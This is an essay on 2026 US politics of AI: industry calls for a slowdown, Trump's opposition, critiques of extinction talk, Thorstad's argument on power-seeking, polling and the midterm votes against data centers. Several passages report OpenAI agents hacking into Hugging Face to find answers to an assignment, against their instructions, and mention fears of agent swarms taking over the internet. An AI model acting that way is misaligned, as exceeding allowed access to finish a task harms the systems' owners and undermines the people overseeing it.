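In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement which said that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026). On 6 September, Sloan (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Pacing consensus*. Pachocki believed that no lab could responsibly keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had agreed on safety standards.

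Six days later Amodei called for an immediate slowdown. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman agreed and that Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Anthropic's head of public policy asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya replied that Amodei was arguing for stopping open source and concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic".

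On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring the gap by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Two days later, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted Axios on how odd it was for businesses to beg for limits on competition. It also raised the usual suspicion that "perhaps they just want regulation to cement their market position".

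These requests cannot settle the question of motive. A company that fears losing control of AI will want rules that bind its rivals too, because stopping alone would only put it behind. So will a company that wants to protect its lead. What the companies do at their own expense is better evidence:

- OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and in mid-August some of its largest runs were still on hold, according to Kahn. This cost it time against its competitors.
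- Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. This is cheaper, but it makes problems harder to hide.
- A researcher at Anthropic resigned publicly in September to warn about the danger. People who leave a company gain little from rules that help it, though they may still own its shares.

Support from companies that were behind also counts against the charge of regulatory capture. By autumn OpenAI had lower revenue than Anthropic, and a general slowdown would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead, yet Altman backed the idea. Musk's support is weaker evidence because Anthropic is a major customer of his data centers. All three could still benefit if a slowdown kept out newcomers and cheap foreign models.

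The companies did not agree on how to slow down. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected to the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He thought perplexity missed much of what makes models capable and was easy to game. He also thought a limit on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success at tasks. Companies carrying out a joint plan to shut out competitors would probably not criticise it in public. But each company may prefer the measure that restrains its rivals most, which is a good reason for someone outside the companies to choose the measure.

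### Trump's position

Trump rejected both the slowdown and the warning behind it. In August he pushed back against new AI controls in Congress, according to PYMNTS's *Trump Pushes Back on AI Rules as Congress Weighs Tighter Controls* (2026). On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, he told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead in AI and he wanted to keep it that way. He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for hyping dangers that he said would never happen, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026).

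Trump went further at the United Nations on 22 September. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that he ordered all US government documents to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". He had been asking his followers on social media for a new name, amid protests over data centers and fears about jobs. He promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in", and said it would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He used the new name as a compliment to the industry, and it is unclear whether he knew that it already referred to the technology Sanders wanted to ban.

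The leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI before that week's United Nations meetings, but neither the United States nor China signed, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

Trump's government was more cautious than his speeches suggested. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the White House met AI companies in early August to discuss a finished framework for testing whether frontier models pose a cybersecurity risk. The framework was voluntary, but a government that thought every warning was a hoax would have no reason to test the models. Even in his United Nations speech, Trump said "we have to be careful", and by November he was worrying that the technology might be "too super".

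Sacks, Vance and Trump had different objections to warnings about AI. Sacks thought frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize" and feared whoever would control it. Vance accepted that there were risks but distrusted the companies' motives. Trump mostly denied the danger.

### Whether politicians use the danger as a pretext

At the United Nations, Trump said that the "very same people" who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years were now predicting that AI would. In its broadest form, the pretext charge is that some people always want the government to restrain industry, and they cite a new emergency when the old one stops persuading people.

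The description fits a few people. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who sponsored the data center bill in the House in 2026, said in 2019 that the world would end in 12 years if people did not address climate change. Scientists had not said that; a United Nations panel had found in 2018 that emissions had to fall by almost half by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5 °C. But the description does not fit Musk, Steve Bannon or Hawley, and the executives who called for a slowdown in September were not known for wanting to restrain industry. Climate change is also a poor example of a false alarm, because scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are causing it.

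One way to test whether a politician's warnings about AI are a tactic is to ask which of his policies would still make sense if AI could never escape human control.

| Policy | Would it still make sense? |
|---|---|
| Sanders's robot tax and 32-hour week | Yes, for the sake of jobs and free time |
| Sanders's public wealth fund | Yes, to share the profits |
| Sanders's halt to data center construction | Mostly. Seven of its eight conditions concern other complaints |
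| Sanders's ban on superintelligence | Partly. It might protect jobs, but much of the bill is about dangerous abilities |
| Hawley's rule that only people may drive trucks | Yes, to protect jobs |
| Hawley's testing bill | Partly. It also covers jobs and civil liberties, but testers would have much less to look for |

Sanders had wanted a shorter working week and more power for workers long before he talked about AI. If he were using the risk of extinction as an excuse for them, he would probably have put it in his October 2025 jobs report. The report does not mention it, although he had told the website Gizmodo that summer that knowledgeable people feared losing control of AI. He also left his economic programme out of the bill that relies most on the danger, the superintelligence ban, which would not tax shares or shorten the working week.

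Some suspicion remains reasonable. The ban would give a federal department power over large companies, which Sanders has long wanted to restrain. He made extinction his main argument only after the public had become alarmed. The argument also did him little political harm, since union leaders backed him and few of his supporters object to attacks on billionaires.

Hawley does better on that last test. He defied Trump and his party's leaders, and he asked for risk tests a year before the alarm of September 2026. But everything he says about AI reflects his older complaint about powerful technology companies, and he called for a national data center moratorium only after midterm voters had shown they disliked data centers. His record is clearer evidence that he is sincere about testing AI than that he is sincere about halting construction.

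The timing looks more suspicious for some possible 2028 presidential candidates. Fortune reported in late September that several had "rushed in recent weeks" to release AI proposals. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan the day before Sanders unveiled his bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California had signed an executive order the week before. They may have seen a political opportunity, or Amodei's essay may have convinced them.

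The executives' calls weaken the charge that Sanders's warnings are a pretext, since Amodei and Altman share his fear even though they would lose a great deal under his economic policies. The calls also make the warning easier to use insincerely, because a politician who has never thought about AI can now quote the companies, and nobody can tell from the quotation whether the politician believes it.

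### The critique from the left

In March 2023, Emily Bender, a linguist, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to work at Google, argued against extinction talk in a reply to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. They and two co-authors accused the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype". They argued that talk of powerful digital minds helps to sell AI systems by crediting them with abilities they do not have. They said it also shifts blame from the companies to the machines and draws attention away from harm that companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's writing and art without permission, and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted rules that would make companies disclose how they build their systems and answer for the results.

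The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, made a related argument in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. It said companies used the promise of human-level AI to override every other concern. A town's complaint about its water, for example, can seem petty next to the prospect of a machine that will soon cure cancer and fix the climate.

This critique is hard to apply to Sanders because he shares most of the critics' concerns about the present, including the unpaid use of people's work. It applies more to his evidence, because when he repeats the predictions of Musk and Bill Gates as confessions, he also repeats their advertising. His December speech came closer to what Bender and Gebru feared, because jobs and privacy had become a lead-up to the larger danger. Experiments are needed to determine whether such talk makes people care less about present harms.

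There is some evidence that companies profit from talking about safety. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* reports that Anthropic's emphasis on safety was helping it win over big businesses. But a bank that wants a reliable chatbot is not buying warnings about extinction. The warnings also seem to hurt AI companies. Baker complained that Amodei was turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centers, which made business harder for everyone in the industry. Amodei blamed a "crisis of trust" instead. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

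Events have weakened the claim that AI systems cannot do what companies say. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion, so it was very unlikely to be a publicity stunt. The complaints about data, labour and concentrated power do not depend on that claim. If anything, they matter more when the systems work, because the companies that own the systems gain more.

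The calls for limits in September and November fit the hype critique in one respect, because they kept the power of the companies' products in the news while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November. But investors were paying for fast growth, and it would be strange for Anthropic to risk that growth for publicity by asking for a law that could stop it from releasing its next model.

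### Thorstad's objection to the argument itself

People can reject the warning without accusing anyone of bad faith. The philosopher David Thorstad does so in a paper on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help an AI system achieve a wide range of goals.
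2. A wide range of AI systems would therefore probably seek power.
3. They would seek so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Thorstad thinks the argument for existential risk needs the third claim, while its defenders mostly argue for the first. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A system could likewise find power useful and still care about people too much to take it from them.

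The usual reply is that developers may give a system the wrong goals by accident. Thorstad agrees that this will happen to some degree, but he does not think anyone has shown that the errors will be large enough to threaten humanity. A system that slightly overvalued green tea, for example, would have a wrong goal but would not be such a threat. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

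Thorstad also examines theorems about power-seeking. The best known, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, shows that most of the ways an agent could value the possible outcomes favour keeping options open over shutting down. Thorstad objects that training does not pick an agent's values at random. Someone who could help an old woman across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her, but having more bad options than good ones does not make a decent person likely to choose a bad one.

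Thorstad concludes that the "unprecedented level of international concern" about existential risk needs "a correspondingly strong argument", and that the argument from power-seeking is not strong enough. He does not claim to show that the risk is zero.

His weakest evidence is the conversation about tumours. A model can give the right answer in a chat and still act badly when it has a task to finish. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face to find answers to an assignment, even though a modern language model can easily explain why hacking is wrong. The incident supports his critics on the second claim, or something close to it, but not on the third, since the agents seem to have been trying only to finish the task.

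It is also unclear how strong the argument for a law needs to be. A modest chance of disaster could justify Hawley's tests, which would cost companies little. Sanders's permanent ban would cost far more if the danger turned out to be imaginary, so Thorstad's objection is stronger against the ban than against the tests. The case for either bill doesn't depend entirely on the risk that machines will seek power. People could use a very capable model to attack a power grid, or hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they could no longer take them back. Thorstad's paper does not address those dangers.

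## What polls and experiments show about public reactions

Most Americans tell pollsters that they worry about AI and want it to slow down, but very few rank it among the issues that matter most to them. In late September 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too fast". The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel for the poll.

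Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. These are Sanders's two main themes. Respondents did not have to choose between the two goals, so the results do not show which they would prioritize.

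Politico commissioned a poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, just after Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Overall, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, with the share at 70% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among those who voted for Donald Trump.

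In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September 2026, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

In late September, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 voters about superintelligence, which it defined as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it. Support for Sanders's ban could differ, because the ban defines superintelligence much more broadly.

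Opposition to data centers was stronger still. In May, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported Gallup's finding that seven in ten American adults opposed an AI data center in their area, with 48% of all adults strongly opposed. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) found that opinion had worsened between January and September, although many people told the Pew Research Center that they were unsure about data centers or had not heard of them. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) also found in June that few people claimed to know a lot about data centers, so opinions could still change.

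### How wording changes the answers

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked almost the same question as Gallup and found much less opposition. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, only 49% opposed new data centers in their area. Another 21% supported them, and 30% chose "neither", an answer that the survey offered. Among those who took a side, opponents made up 70%:

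49 ÷ (49 + 21) = 0.70

Although that is the same as Gallup's figure, the "neither" option probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Strong opponents have little reason to choose "neither", yet 48% of Gallup's respondents were strongly opposed and only 31% of Annenberg's were. Gallup also asked about AI data centers, while Annenberg's question did not mention AI. In November, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gave a figure between the two.

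An April poll by Fox News (2026) and YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, from March, help show that other questions about AI are just as sensitive to wording.

| Subject | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| What AI developers should do | Pause, 48%; continue, 31% (Politico) | Stop until someone can evaluate safety, 30%; slow down, 47%; two other options (Quinnipiac) |
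| Danger to humanity | Concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival", 73% (Quinnipiac) | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race, 41% (YouGov) |
| Which party would handle AI better | Democrats, 51%; Republicans, 46% (Fox News) | Democrats, 23%; Republicans, 21%; neither, 39% (AP-NORC) |

When polls asked what AI developers should do and offered slowing down as an option, fewer than a third of respondents wanted them to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same in September. Sanders's superintelligence bill therefore goes further than the options most respondents chose, though none of these questions asked about a permanent ban like his.

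Poll questions can also make caution seem to have no drawbacks. In Quinnipiac's survey, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but the question did not mention China. A Fox News poll in December 2025 asked voters to choose between careful development, to manage risks, and rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). This suggests that the argument about China persuades voters less than it persuades politicians, though the wording may have favored careful development, since few people like to describe themselves as careless.

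Wording cannot explain every disagreement between polls. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll from early March in which 26% of voters viewed AI favourably and 46% unfavourably. In July the polling company HarrisX found almost the reverse, 56% favourable and 36% unfavourable, according to *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026). More people were neutral or undecided in NBC's poll, but excluding them still leaves 36% favourable for NBC and 61% for HarrisX. HarrisX also asked whether AI could help people spend less time on repetitive tasks, and 72% agreed. If that question came first, it may have led people to rate AI more favourably. A politician can find a poll to support almost any claim about whether Americans like AI, but polls more consistently show that Americans want it to move more slowly.

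### How the parties have moved since 2025

A Pew survey in June 2025 found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to the Pew text in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In earlier years Republicans had been more worried than Democrats.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers about the same fear over time. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Democrats were also 22 points more likely than Republicans by then to say that AI was developing too fast, but that is a different question, so it cannot measure the change in concern about extinction.

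Sanders's speeches may have contributed to the rise among liberals, but so may Trump's enthusiasm for the industry or the break-in at Hugging Face, and the polls cannot separate their effects. Trump rejected a slowdown on 13 September, but AP-NORC found two weeks later that most Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast, so they had not simply adopted his view.

Some research finds little political divide. Clearer Thinking, which compared 16 worries about AI, found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, found that ideology did not affect support for regulating AI. But only 2,012 respondents were American, and an estimate for all seven countries combined could hide a divide in one of them.

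AP-NORC found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise human control, workers and innovation, but Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm, and Republicans about economic growth and competition with other countries. The climate condition in Sanders's data center bill is therefore likely to reduce Republican support for the bill.

Young people's opinions also seem to have changed. In January, Fox News found that voters under 30 were less likely than older voters to say that people were adopting AI too quickly. By September, AP-NORC found adults under 30 more concerned about AI than those over 60. The two polls surveyed different groups, but *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also found young adults' concern rising, especially about jobs. Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University,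 found that Americans' views of AI had become less favourable after improving for two years, and that the change was greatest among the young.

Some public expectations about AI held steady through the alarm of summer 2026. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March, before the Hugging Face break-in and the executives' warnings.

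### Worry without priority

In late May and early June, the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 voters. 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought it likely and included AI.

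Jain's title is an overstatement, because people can care about an issue they rank third or fourth. Some may expect extinction to come long after their own deaths, or doubt that any politician can prevent it. Others may have ticked "likely" without thinking about what extinction would mean.

AI still ranked low in September, when the warnings were at their loudest. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll of 1,502 voters, who put AI last on a list of 13 issues. A new organisation founded by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had opposed in his unsuccessful run for Congress in New York, commissioned the poll. The group had reason to hope for a higher rank, so its own preferences are unlikely to explain the result. Half the voters said AI was moving too fast. Voters in both parties also agreed that the public should decide AI's future rather than billionaires in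 Silicon Valley, which is also Sanders's argument, but few people would choose billionaires when the alternative is "the public".

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that elites and institutions largely determine policy on issues the public does not consider important. Because AI ranks low among voters' concerns, a senator who votes against legislation on superintelligence may lose few votes even if most constituents support it. By tying AI to jobs or household bills, politicians can reach people who would never base their vote on AI alone.

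Fewer people fear for their own jobs than want the government to protect workers. Annenberg found that 28% of adults were very or somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The share was 37% among Democrats and 21% among Republicans. Another 30% of adults were not working, so the share among people with jobs was about 40%. Electricity may worry people at least as much as job losses. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a poll in which 29% gave higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, 24% gave blackouts and 21% gave job losses. Two of those answers were about electricity, which may have made the subject seem more important.

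In AP-NORC's survey, 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI and 67% disapproved, but Democrats gained little because the largest group trusted neither party. AI companies did worse, with 74% in Quinnipiac's poll having little or no trust in their leaders. Yet about half the people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, which helps explain why Sanders can cite executives' warnings as evidence while attacking the executives as oligarchs. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, so the critics who call them hype had persuaded a sizeable minority.

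### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Polls cannot show how a warning changes the people who hear it, because Sanders's listeners may already differ from everyone else before they hear him. Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by randomly assigning people to read different messages. If the groups are large enough, a difference in their answers afterwards probably comes from what they read.

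*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) used this method to test one of the left's main objections to extinction talk. The three experiments, run in 2024, included 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

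Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes (on a scale from 1 to 5), how likely those outcomes were within ten years (1 to 10), and how large their impact would be (1 to 10). The table compares readers of the existential headlines with the control group.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 | +0.25 |
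| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up by one point while the rest stay the same. The effect is modest, but readers saw only five headlines. "Not significant" here means that chance could easily explain the result after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none were true, three or four would normally pass the usual significance test by chance.

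The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of immediate harm, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Reading about extinction probably does not make people much less worried about present harms, but the results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. The impact ratings are also hard to interpret. People rated the impact of existential harms about as high as that of immediate ones, although it is difficult to see how bias or misinformation could be as bad as the end of humanity. They may have put anything very bad near the top of the scale.

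Survey respondents can also rate every AI risk as worrying, while a Senate committee has time for only a few bills. Concern about extinction is therefore more likely to crowd out concern about jobs in a legislature than among voters, if it does so at all. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's findings count against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but says that warnings about the future could still affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

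Sanders usually warns about extinction and job losses together, but no group in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read about existential and immediate risks side by side. Their results suggest that he can talk about extinction without making his audience forget about jobs, but they don't show that talking about both persuades more people.

### Messages about jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. They suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no experience of anything like an AI takeover. As further evidence, they point out that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the open letters of 2023, while searches for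 "AI regulation" rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

The researchers belong to groups that include the Seismic Foundation, and they want stronger rules on AI. But they believe the risk of extinction is real, so they had no obvious reason to want that message to fail. They advise building support through everyday worries, which would then create demand for laws against the larger risks. This is the reverse of the pretext charge against Sanders, because Trippenbach and colleagues would use worries about jobs and children to win support for protection against catastrophe. Voters who supported a law because of jobs might be surprised to find that it mainly regulated the training of new models.

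The test also came before the Hugging Face break-in. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did change public opinion about a threat to civilisation. They attribute this to many viewers' memories of the bombing of cities in the Second World War. A widely reported case of AI agents escaping their developer's control could play a similar role for superintelligence, though a break-in at a software company is much harder to picture than a burning city.

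Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that the incident did help. In July and August 2026 Engagious played messages about AI risk to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel from moment to moment. The most persuasive case for safety rules worked with all four groups and had three parts:

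1. Current problems, such as jobs, data centers, privacy and harm to children.
2. Emerging problems, with the Hugging Face break-in as the example.
3. Future catastrophes that people could cause with AI.

Sanders's April 2026 op-ed followed much the same order, but he had no break-in to describe in the middle. The break-in story connects the beginning and end of the argument well because it describes something that has already happened and involves machines acting against their instructions. This evidence suggests that Sanders gave up part of the case that appealed most widely when he turned mainly to extinction in December.

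These results are consistent with those of Trippenbach and colleagues. Extinction may be a poor opening argument but still be acceptable to people who have already agreed with two other complaints. However, focus groups are small, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to hear the parts in a different order or to hear only one of them, so the story about Hugging Face might have worked just as well alone.

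Researchers could test whether combining the arguments helps by randomly giving people a message about jobs, one about extinction, both or neither, and then asking whether they support a particular bill, such as one to pause AI development. Suppose the jobs message alone raised support by 6 points and the extinction message alone by 3. If both together raised it by 9, the effects would add up. If they raised it by only 6, the extinction message would have added nothing to the jobs message, and if by 4, it would have driven away some people the jobs message had won over.

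### Whether the speaker's party matters

Voters who know little about an issue can form an opinion using a party cue, which is a sign of where a party stands, such as a well-known politician's name. Few voters know much about AI policy, so they may be especially open to such cues. Republicans who want AI to slow down could change their minds if they came to see it as Sanders's idea.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Harris would have done a better job than Trump of regulating AI, and 73% of Democrats said she would, compared with 8% of Republicans. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the center, emphasised the "relative lack of partisan polarization on AI", because the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. But the 65-point gap on AI is still large, about three times the gap between the parties on whether AI is moving too fast. Naming two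 rival politicians seems to turn a question about AI largely into one about the politicians, though someone who dislikes Harris may also dislike AI.

Populist language can do well with voters. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that favours AI rules, tested statements for and against AI in January 2026. One of the two most popular accused AI of working against "the working man" to install a "rich and powerful elite", much as Hawley had done in his 2025 speech. Voters were almost evenly divided on the investor Marc Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. Sanders could also have made the complaint about the working man, and it would be useful to know how many Republicans would still agree with it if it were attributed to him instead of Hawley.

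Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not test the effect of a politician's party, and all their headlines imitated one newspaper. Opinion may also depend on whom people blame. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians, argues that parties' ability to exploit AI politically will depend on who the public thinks wins and loses from it. Voters who blame billionaires may be open to Sanders's wealth fund, while those who blame foreign rivals may prefer Bannon's ban on chip sales.

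People may also support each part of an argument without supporting a bill that contains all of them. Researchers can study such packages with a conjoint experiment, in which people judge several versions of a policy whose features vary at random. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* used one to compare designs for AI regulation. The same method could show which of the eight conditions in Sanders's bill raise voters' support and which lower it.

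## AI in the 2026 midterm elections

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and developers lost 40 of them. The same day, Democrats who had campaigned against the growth of data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The measures and the winners' main proposals concerned electricity, water, land and taxes, and none of the measures was about superintelligence.

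### The local measures

Early reports said voters had decided 40 of 41 measures against data centers, and later reports said 46 of 47. Both figures come from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. They differ because the larger one covers the whole year, as McCauley (2026) explains in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. It includes six measures that voters decided before November, all against data centers.

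In both scores, Ballotpedia counts a result as limiting data centers if voters approved a restriction or rejected a measure that would have helped a developer. On 3 November, voters approved 27 measures against data centers and rejected 13 in favour of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| Type of measure | Number | What voters did |
|---|---|---|
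| Ban on all data centers | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as a ban on large sites only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, a public vote on big projects, or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Advisory statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Advisory statement of support | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning or other permission for a particular project or site | 6 | Rejected |
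| Extra review of industrial projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Rejected |

Nine of the 40 results against data centers were advisory and changed no law. Harwood's was the only result that favoured data centers, though a voter could oppose extra rules for industry without liking data centers.

Voters in Trenton, Ohio, approved Issue 17 by 80% to 20%, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts (Knobel, 2026, *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*). That limit is close to the 20-megawatt threshold in Sanders's federal moratorium bill. It could allow a small data center serving local businesses but not a large AI campus.

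The organisers of Trenton's data center ban hoped to keep out an 18-building Amazon campus, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*. The vote blocked the city's plan to annex 600 acres for an Amazon project, Nissley (2026) reported in *Trenton votes to ban data centers*. Its effect on construction already under way was less clear. Nissley thought it made the future of a Prologis data center uncertain, while Rogelberg expected it not to affect a four-building campus being built nearby.

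In Wilmington, city leaders asked voters to rezone four rural residential sites for light industry so that a data center project could go ahead. About 80% of voters rejected each request. Ballotpedia counts these as four results, although they concerned one project. Counting Wilmington once would change the November tally to 37 of 38.

Voters in Piqua, a city of 20,000 people, went furthest. They banned data centers by about two to one. They also recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving Meta's planned data center there, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. The data center could draw 1.4 gigawatts, 56 times Trenton's limit.

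In the village of Perry, by contrast, more than 87% of voters supported a measure that requires developers who want certain tax breaks to offer financial guarantees, which protect the village if the promised tax revenue never arrives. The measure does not ban data centers. A ban was not on the ballot, so the result cannot show that voters preferred guarantees to a ban, but it does show that a vote "against data centers" can be a vote for better terms.

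The movement against data centers had grown quickly. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed the country's first anti-data-center referendum by about two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). Monterey Park, California, later approved a permanent ban by 10,321 votes to 1,362, or 88%. The city told voters the ban would protect air, drinking water and public health and avoid higher electricity and water rates, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

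People gave similar reasons in November. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributed the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. A company had proposed a 150-megawatt gas plant near Upper Sandusky, Ohio, a city of fewer than 7,000 people, to sell power to a data center next door. It had not said who would run the data center. A farmer who leads a group opposed to corporate concentration in agriculture worried about losing farmland. The city's voters approved a ban.

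No state held a statewide vote on data centers. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that campaigners in Ohio missed the July deadline to collect 413,487 signatures for a constitutional amendment banning data centers above 25 megawatts, and now hope for a vote in November 2027. Four more local measures were due for a vote in December in Arkansas, Maine and North Dakota.

### Texas, Ohio and Georgia

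In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, after blaming him for the speed of data center construction. She promised a moratorium until Texas had new laws on electricity and on protecting property rights, air and water. Legislators could pass them in a session that runs until the middle of 2027, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). But Abbott had told the state's environmental regulator on 21 September to stop issuing permits for data centers. Both candidates supported some kind of halt by election day, so the result cannot show how many Texans wanted one.

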